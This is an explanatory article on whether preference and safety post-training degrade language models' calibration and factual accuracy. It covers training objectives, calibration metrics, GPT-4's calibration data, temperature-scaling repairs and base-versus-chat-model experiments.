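# Does harmlessness and preference training cost language models calibration and factual accuracy?

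## Calibration, factual accuracy and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that takes some text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have gone through two broad kinds of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text. In the second, developers train it to give answers that people prefer and to refuse requests that could do harm. The second kind makes the model usable as an assistant, but it may also make the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right, or make its answers less accurate.

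Calibration is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and factual accuracy is whether its answers are correct. These are separate concerns, and both are often confused with how often the model declines to answer. Declining more or less often changes both measurements even if nothing else about the model has changed. A single training change can improve one of the three and damage another.

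### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text. Training adjusts it to give a higher probability to each token that actually came next in the training data. The data doesn't label statements as true or false; as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. The objective does favor calibrated probabilities, because if a token follows 70% of the time, the model's average loss is lowest when it gives that token a probability of 70%.

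The term "base model" is used loosely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose every training stage is public. The team trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then on 100 billion more in a "midtraining" stage that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. Because this base model has already trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text, a comparison that starts from it will miss any effects that text had.

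Everything after the base model is post-training. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers:

$$L_{SFT} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable, whether or not the model had already learned the facts in that answer.

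Next comes preference training, which works from judgments of which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks one. A separate network, the reward model $r$, then learns to predict the pick:

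$$L_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))]$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer the first answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training raises the reward of the answer people chose relative to the one they rejected, so truth affects the reward only to the extent that the people choosing noticed it and cared about it.

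The language model then trains, often with an algorithm called PPO, to score well on that reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model writes. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{ref}$, which is normally the model after SFT. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

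Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the new probability of an answer is its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that everything sums to one. Read backwards, this gives the reward as $\beta$ times the log of new probability over old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

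$$L_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimizing the loss makes the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training, with the largest updates on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, which tends to sharpen the model's probabilities.

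Developers use the same methods for safety training as for other fine-tuning, but with different examples, such as refusals for the model to copy or pairs of answers in which the safer one is marked as better. Rafailov and colleagues mention work in which a language model, rather than a person, judges the answers using a written rubric. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness examples. It has about 100,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. An experiment on mixed data like this cannot by itself show whether the helpfulness or the harmlessness examples changed the model.

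Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Unlike earlier stages, RLVR therefore includes correctness in the objective, but it still leaves out confidence. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows, and under this simple scheme "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Some versions also drop the drift penalty, including *Olmo 3*'s reinforcement learning stage, which ran on about 105,000 prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

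### Scoring confidence

A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct, and likewise at every other level. This is a property of a set of answers, so checking it means sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its share correct. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out the usual summary numbers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap in the diagram, weighted by how many of the $N$ answers fall in each bin $B_m$:

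$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, |acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)|$$

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$Brier = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC looks only at order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

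$$AUROC = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. Its confidence is 0.3 above its accuracy in the first group and equal to it in the second, so ECE is 0.15. The squared errors add up to 3.3 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, and dividing the total of 5.7 by twenty answers gives a Brier score of 0.285. AUROC is 0.5, because correct answers are no more likely than wrong ones to have the higher confidence. The table compares this model with two others that also get twelve of twenty right.

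| Confidence and results | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90% (six right), ten at 60% (six right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| All twenty at 60% (twelve right) | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 90% (nine right), ten at 30% (three right) | 0 | 0.150 | 0.81 |

The second and third models both have perfect ECE, but a user can learn a lot about which answers to trust from the third and nothing from the second. Only the other two columns show this difference.

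This is the practical side of a theoretical point. A scoring rule is proper, in the definition that Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use, if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. The Brier score passes. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the model reports $q$, the expected squared error is

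$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and the only way to minimize it is to set $q = p$. ECE fails. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, take events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE that shrinks toward zero as the events pile up. A forecaster who reports each true probability has an ECE of at least one third, because no two forecasts are the same, and each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. That version of ECE has no bins. Binning makes the penalty for honesty milder, but Hartline and colleagues show that the constant forecast still never does worse than the varied forecasts it averages.

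The Brier score does not go to zero for a calibrated model (the second row of the table scores 0.240) because it mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration metrics should play no part in judging the quality of probabilities. That seems right for choosing between two systems, but it goes too far when the question is whether training has changed what "90%" means. ECE measures exactly that, and is useful as long as it is reported with the Brier score and AUROC.

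These numbers need not change with accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, while calibration also depends on how much confidence it gives that answer. A model that goes from 60% to 95% confidence on every question gives the same answers as before but becomes badly overconfident. Accuracy can also improve while calibration worsens. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), post-training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 67.7% to 69.8%, but also raised its ECE from 0.04 to 0.24. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found the same pattern in earlier neural networks, whose miscalibration grew even as their classification errors fell. It also found that temperature scaling, a simple rescaling of the outputs after training, often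 repaired the miscalibration.

### Three measures of confidence

All of this assumes that the model's confidence is a known number. There are three common ways to get one.

Token probability is the probability the model gives to its own answer text. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 90% each come to 73%. Researchers often correct for length, which brings the figure back to 90%. On multiple-choice questions, they usually read the probabilities of the letters A to D. In a variant called P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of "true".

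Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, as a percentage or in words such as "fairly likely".

Researchers measure sampled agreement by asking a model the same question many times and counting how often it gives its most common answer. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses ten repeats, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a hundred.

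Token probability, agreement between sampled answers and a stated percentage can give different estimates of a model's confidence because they measure different things. Token probability belongs to one particular wording, so the probability of a single fact is divided between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Agreement can pool the wordings, but it depends on how much randomness the sampling allows. A stated percentage is more generated text, and post-training can change how a model writes about its certainty without changing the underlying probabilities, or the reverse. Chat models also tend to begin with "Sure" or "Certainly", and the probability of that first token is little evidence of confidence in the answer.

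The gaps between these measures are large. Wei and colleagues found that every model they tested overstated its confidence in words, while how often OpenAI's o1-preview repeated an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared two of the measures on identical questions from a hard ten-option exam, on which its main models got 16% to 29% right. Stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The researchers' software could not read any confidence from some replies, a separate failure that is easy to hide by excluding those replies.

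Nobody has settled which measure is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons in which stated confidence beat sampled probabilities, token probability did better on less common questions, and agreement beat stated confidence. It also shows that the measure that appears best can change depending on how the measures are compared, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that post-training harms calibration should therefore specify the measure used.

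### Right, wrong and unanswered

Accuracy needs the same care, because a model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or give no answer. A false statement presented as fact is a hallucination. A model may decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge (abstention) or because the request seems harmful or sensitive (refusal). These outcomes define four rates: the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of answered questions that are correct, the share of all questions answered wrongly (the error rate), and the share of all questions declined (the abstention rate, which in most benchmarks also includes refusals).

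Refusals alone can change which of two models scores higher on accuracy. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a chemistry test and gets 60 right. Model B would get 64 right if it answered everything, but safety training has made it refuse 20 questions that sound dangerous, 12 of which it would have answered correctly. That leaves B with 52 right and 28 wrong. B then scores lower than A over all questions (52% to 60%) but higher over answered questions (65% to 60%).

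The same pattern appears in real models. The lower half of the table uses OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues' set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Correct, all questions | Correct, answered questions | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Model B | 52% | 65% | 28% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 46% | 26% | 52% |

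o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy but gives wrong answers nearly three times as often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two models tie at 38.8% correct, but their hallucination rates are 30% and 58.7% because the first abstains far more.

"Hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, so o4-mini's rate is 75%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, count wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, which would put o4-mini at about 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini at 33%. Their benchmark also has a net score, correct minus wrong, with no penalty for declining. This discourages guessing, but a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. In the autumn of 2026, which model led still depended on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026)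 had Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon first on the net score.

A model with good confidence estimates may still answer when its confidence is low. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this by raising the penalty for wrong answers. Calibration held steady, but the models still failed to abstain when they should have. Abstention does affect measured calibration, because ECE normally covers only the questions a model answered. If the first model in the calibration table declined to give its ten overconfident answers, its ECE would fall from 0.15 to zero with no change in its confidence values.

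### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experiment can show that a training stage changed calibration or accuracy only if it compares the model before and after that stage and keeps everything else the same. Six things matter most in this comparison.

- The starting model. Two chatbots from different companies differ in everything. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) does better by training one model in three ways on questions from the same sources, though that model had already gone through post-training, so the study cannot speak to the step from a base model. Checkpoints after every stage help most. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that post-training made models worse on average at telling human from AI text, and in the two models with such checkpoints the change came during SFT. A simple before-and-after test could have blamed preference training.
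- The prompt format. Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, which marks who is speaking, and base models don't. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore tested each post-trained model both with the template and without it.
- Examples in the prompt. A few well-chosen examples can make a base model act much like an assistant, as Laubrock notes. If the base model gets five solved questions and the assistant none, the result mixes training with prompting.
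- Answer length. Longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong and have lower raw probabilities. Training changes length on purpose: Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference data for one *Olmo 3* model to make it brief. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) keeps answers at about 3.2 tokens at every stage.
- Grading. Wei and colleagues mark a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges it, and Jackson and colleagues have an extra category for partly correct ones. A model that has learned to hedge or to round off will score differently under the two schemes with the same knowledge.
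- The treatment of refusals. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) put "I don't know", a refusal and a vague reply into one category, which hides the difference between a model that lacks a fact and one that withholds it. Instructions to the model count too, since Jackson and colleagues tell it to answer only if confident and many other tests do not. One remedy is to score both versions on the questions that both of them answered, and to report how many questions that leaves out.

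## GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, and what developers report now

Researchers who say post-training harms calibration usually cite two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the same questions, the GPT-4 base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, and the post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074. OpenAI says only that post-training "hurts calibration significantly" and gives no cause.

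### The two plots

The questions come from a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI did not say which questions it used or how many. It measured confidence as the token probability the model gave each answer letter, A to D. It then sorted these probabilities into bins and compared the confidence in each bin with the share of its options that were correct.

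Counting all four options can make the error look smaller than counting only the chosen answer. Suppose a model always gives its top letter a probability of 95% and is right 80% of the time, a gap of 15 points. The other three letters average 1.7% and are correct 6.7% of the time, a gap of 5 points. The average gap over the four letters is 7.5 points, half the gap for the chosen answers. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the ECE, but if it used the plotted bins, 0.074 could mean that GPT-4 was about 15 points overconfident in the answers it gave. Comparing this number with an ECE from another paper is therefore risky.

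A drop in accuracy probably doesn't explain the change. The base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the professional and academic exams that OpenAI tried. Post-training also raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. So GPT-4 seems to have kept its knowledge while its probabilities became less reliable indicators of whether its answers were right.

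How much worse GPT-4's calibration is after post-training depends on the questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam, using the probability each model gave its chosen answer. Where GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. These figures cover one confidence level, and the two models differ in much more than size, but they suggest that GPT-4's calibration error of 0.074 doesn't hold for all questions.

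### What happened between the two plots

The second plot is labeled "ppo", after the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the last stage of training. Before that stage, OpenAI's human trainers supplied example answers for supervised fine-tuning and rankings for a reward model. OpenAI then used the algorithm to train GPT-4 against that reward model.

OpenAI included safety training throughout this process. It told the trainers to reward refusals of certain kinds of request, and it mixed synthetic examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. During PPO, it added a second reward signal from copies of GPT-4 that classified replies using a written rubric, for example as a refusal in the desired style or as disallowed content. OpenAI calls these classifiers rule-based reward models. GPT-4 received extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that looked similar.

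OpenAI also trained against hallucinations at the same time. In one procedure, GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in its own reply, rewrote the reply without them and checked the new version, repeating this up to five times. OpenAI then used the original and corrected replies as a comparison to train the reward model. Any of these steps could have raised or lowered the model's confidence.

The plots therefore don't show whether safety training, or even preference training, caused the loss of calibration, since all of it could have happened during supervised fine-tuning. Separating the causes would require at least two more models, one from just after fine-tuning and one trained with PPO but without the refusal rewards. OpenAI published neither, and it also withheld how it built its datasets.

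The prompt format is another possible cause. OpenAI doesn't state whether it gave both models the questions in the same format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in the chat format, which might account for part of the apparent damage to calibration.

### A repair with one number

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had seen something similar eight months earlier. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), they found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the models saw the lettered options before choosing. A few solved examples also helped. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, even in their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

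They then ran what they call a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but raising one setting, the temperature, from 1 to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

Temperature scaling works on the raw scores, called logits, that a model computes before it turns them into probabilities. If option $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

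$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between logits and so evens out the probabilities. Suppose the logits for the four options are 5, 2, 1 and 0:

| Option | Logit | Probability at $T = 1$ | Logit divided by 2.5 | Probability at $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 93.0% | 2.0 | 61.0% |
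| B | 2 | 4.6% | 0.8 | 18.4% |
| C | 1 | 1.7% | 0.4 | 12.3% |
| D | 0 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 8.3% |

If the model is right on about 60% of questions like this one, the 93% was badly overconfident and the 61% is about right.

To find a good temperature, researchers take questions with known answers and pick the $T$ that minimizes the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct option. If ten questions have the logits above, and A is correct for six and B for four, the average loss is 1.27 at $T = 1$ and 0.97 at $T = 2.5$. The loss is higher at $T = 1$ because B gets a probability of only 4.6% even when it is correct.

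Dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change their order. A stays first and D stays last, so the model picks the same answers and its accuracy does not change. But the order of confidence between questions can change. For example, if the top option has a single close rival on one question and three weaker rivals on another, the top options might start at 73% and 75% but fall to 59% and 45% at $T = 2.5$. AUROC can therefore change a little, although fitting a temperature does not aim to improve it.

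Why would one number undo so much of RLHF's effect? Kadavath and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. The RLHF objective shows when that would act exactly like a lower temperature. In its ideal solution, an answer's new probability is its old one times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled. If the reward $r$ happens to equal $a \log \pi_{ref}$, so that it is higher for answers the model already found likely, then

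$$\pi_{new} \propto \pi_{ref}^{\,1 + a/\beta}$$

This multiplies all the logits by $1 + a/\beta$, and a temperature of $1 + a/\beta$ restores the old probabilities exactly. A real reward model also gives high scores to some answers that had low probability under the earlier model, and no single temperature can reverse that. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change can't correct.

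### Where one temperature fails

Temperature scaling cannot restore information that the probabilities have lost. If a model gives 93% to right and wrong answers alike, a higher temperature lowers both to, say, 61%. That may bring ECE close to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.5. Some evidence suggests that RLHF causes this kind of damage too. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the token probabilities of Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, both on ECE and on a score that depends on how well confidence ranks the answers. It proposes asking the model to state its confidence and applying temperature scaling to that number, which often cut ECE by more than half for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2.

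Adjusting the temperature also does little to improve how a model expresses certainty in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested RLHF models at the maximum temperature, which makes their text most varied, and they were still more likely to use confident phrases than hedged ones.

A single temperature may also not correct calibration well everywhere. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts in different places, so they trained a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token. Their method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

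The most practical problem is that a temperature fitted on one kind of question may be wrong for another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they fitted the temperature on questions like those in the test, every model's ECE was between 0.02 and 0.06. Fitting it on data from a different domain left two of the four models worse calibrated than they were without scaling. Kadavath and colleagues' single value of 2.5 worked on three evaluations, but these results are a reason not to expect that in general.

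Jin and colleagues' alternative, CALM, changes the model itself by replacing the single temperature with a multiplier and a shift for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts these to spread the model's probabilities more evenly on held-out prompts, without needing the correct answers. That alone would make every option equally likely, so CALM also requires the model's weights to keep fitting ordinary training examples. The table gives the results after training on general instructions and testing on 3,000 multiple-choice questions.

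| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CALM | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

CALM lowered ECE on all four models, but Mistral, which improved the most, lost eight points of accuracy, which is a lot to give up for better confidence estimates. The Llama and Mistral results also varied noticeably between training runs with different random seeds. ECE can be misleading when reported without accuracy. With a simplified version of CALM, Mistral reached an ECE of 0.092 while its accuracy fell to 25.8%, about what guessing among four options would give.

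On free-form trivia, where confidence was the share of sampled answers with the same meaning, CALM cut the average error across the four models from 0.085 to 0.067. But when the fitting data matched the test questions, temperature scaling beat CALM on every model. Someone who has labeled examples of the questions a model will be used for should probably start with temperature scaling, which takes less compute and can't reduce accuracy.

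These repairs can also perform quite differently in another team's tests. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a short round of extra fine-tuning cut the ECE of preference-trained models from 14–20% to 2–7%, though further fine-tuning for better performance brought some of the error back. When Jin and colleagues ran that method on their four models with training data from another domain, ECE stayed at 17% or higher.

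### What developers report now

Most other developers haven't followed OpenAI in reporting calibration, and OpenAI itself seems to have stopped. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Olmo 3. Each report included results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none included calibration. The review is an illustration rather than a full survey, and they accept that they may have missed isolated cases. They blame the omission more on habit than on difficulty, since many standard benchmarks already provide what is needed to calculate calibration.

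Some developers publish how often a model is right, wrong or unsure. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes 100Q-Hard, an internal test of difficult factual questions answered without web search. The model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, according to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. That leaves 27% wrong, so 69% of the answers it gave were correct. Anthropic's main measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, for a net score of about 33. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

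In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error, so incorrect answers must have increased slightly more than correct ones. Accuracy alone would have shown an improvement.

OpenAI's recent cards are harder to use for this purpose. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single test under hallucinations, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", and so does the October update for two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT 5.5* that the hallucination test in an earlier OpenAI card used real conversations that users had flagged. Such conversations help check whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but they are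 not a typical sample of questions, so the results can't give an overall error rate.

Independent tests such as AA-Omniscience make it easier to compare companies' models, but neither they nor the system cards can show the effect of a particular training stage. Mythos 5.1 may abstain less than Mythos 5 because Anthropic changed the base model, the example answers, the preference data or several of these. The shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions also don't measure how confident a model was in its answers.

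Some refusals may not come from training. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. A test with many biology questions could therefore show different abstention rates for the two products.

Developers could answer much of this by testing each base model and its finished version on the same questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and by testing the checkpoints in between. Outside researchers can make that comparison only when a company releases its base model, so most of the controlled evidence comes from open models.

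## Six open models tested with and without the chat format

The chat format was one possible cause of GPT-4's apparent loss of calibration. In June 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested open models with and without it. On average, the format accounted for about a sixth of the rise in calibration error, and changes to the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) accounted for the rest.

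### Three conditions

The experiment used six pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the finished assistant. There was a smaller and a larger pair from each of three families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. Each base model got MMLU questions in a plain prompt that listed the four options and ended with "Answer:". The tuned model got the same plain prompt, and then its own chat template with the question in the user's message and "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's reply. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter that came next.

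Starting the reply with "Answer:" makes a letter the natural next token, which helps with a weakness of this measure. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token probabilities of tuned models often don't match the answers the models go on to write, especially on sensitive topics where a refusal is likely.

Each cell below gives results for the base model, the tuned model with the plain prompt, and the tuned model with the chat template, in that order.

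| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 / 68.8 / 69.1 | 0.066 / 0.118 / 0.167 | 0.171 / 0.189 / 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 / 78.6 / 79.3 | 0.057 / 0.080 / 0.109 | 0.123 / 0.141 / 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 / 69.8 / 73.0 | 0.043 / 0.240 / 0.242 | 0.171 / 0.239 / 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 / 82.1 / 83.2 | 0.040 / 0.113 / 0.137 | 0.114 / 0.128 / 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 / 57.0 / 58.1 | 0.062 / 0.384 / 0.421 | 0.197 / 0.381 / 0.416 |
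| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 / 74.4 / 74.5 | 0.103 / 0.223 / 0.245 | 0.142 / 0.226 / 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1 / 71.8 / 72.9 | 0.062 / 0.193 / 0.220 | 0.153 / 0.217 / 0.232 |

With the prompt unchanged, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. All six tuned models were more accurate but worse calibrated than their base models, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the worse calibration.

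The effects varied widely between models. Tuning alone raised ECE by 2.2 points in the larger Llama model and by 32.2 in the smaller Gemma model. Without that Gemma model, the average rise would be 9.3 points. The template's share of the total ranged from about 1% for Qwen3 4B to about half for both Llama models.

Some of the tuned models had little room to get worse. A model that gave 100% to every answer and was right 74.5% of the time would have an ECE of 0.255, and Gemma 3 27B with the template is at 0.245. The template may therefore affect confidence more than it affects ECE.

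Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they used the probabilities of all four letters, as OpenAI's plots did, but their numbers look like scores for the chosen letter alone. With the template, Gemma 3 4B is right 58.1% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.416. If the score were averaged over all four letters, with probabilities summing to one, a model with that accuracy could score at most 0.32. If only the chosen letter counted and the model always gave it 100%, its Brier score and ECE would both be 0.419, very close to the figures in the table. The comparison between conditions still holds, but comparing these ECEs with GPT-4's 0.074 would be a mistake.

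The question set also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would probably show an ECE of a few hundredths by chance. The 2.2-point rise for Llama 3.1 70B could therefore be noise, but the rises for the Gemma models and Qwen3 4B are far too large to be.

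### Uncertainty about the answer and about its format

He, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested tuned models without the chat format before Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, contrary to the later paper's account of earlier work. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, the 2023 paper, mostly used plain prompts and checked the chat format in an appendix. With five solved examples in the prompt, accuracy and ECE were similar with and without the chat format. The format mattered more without examples. In chat form, the tuned models were then underconfident when the reply had to start with a bare letter and overconfident when an opening bracket came before the letter.

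He and colleagues explain this by splitting the probability of an answer in two:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

Here $F$ is the format of the reply, such as starting with a letter rather than with "Let's think step by step". The last factor is the probability that the model uses that format, and the one before it is the probability of this particular answer given that format. Suppose a base model starts with a letter 40% of the time and picks B in 70% of those cases. The measured probability of B is then only 28%, although the model favors B quite strongly. Solved examples in the prompt can raise the 40% to nearly 100% without changing the 70%, which brings the measured probability of B to about 70%.

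This matches what they saw in Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without examples, the base models put little probability on any answer letter and looked underconfident. With five examples, the larger ones were well calibrated. The tuned versions were overconfident in plain prompts, and showing them the format through examples did not correct this.

He and colleagues tested the explanation directly in a small training experiment. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama on the simple task of judging whether two Quora questions were duplicates. The answers looked like "(A" or "(B", and they varied which tokens counted toward the loss. When only the bracket counted, the model learned the format and stayed about as well calibrated on MMLU as the base model given five examples. The model became overconfident on MMLU, which it had not trained on, when the letter counted, with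 or without the bracket.

So learning to reply in a new format need not damage calibration, but training on the answers themselves can, because it pushes the probability of each example answer toward 100%. The bracket trick works only for multiple choice, because an open answer has no single token that carries the format. He and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

They also tried to repair the tuned model's calibration by choosing the temperature that brought its probabilities closest to the base model's, using only five example questions per task. This improved Llama-2-Chat 70B's calibration on all seven of their tasks, whereas ordinary temperature scaling with five examples did not improve all seven. Results varied within MMLU, where ECE fell from 31 to 5 points on professional law but rose from 9 to 19 on high school biology. The repair also needs a well-calibrated base model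 that the user can run, which rules out most commercial assistants.

Together, the two studies indicate that changed weights are the main cause on multiple-choice questions. They account for about five sixths of the effect on average in the models from 2024 and 2025, but closer to half in the Llama pairs.

### The same answer from the model or from the user

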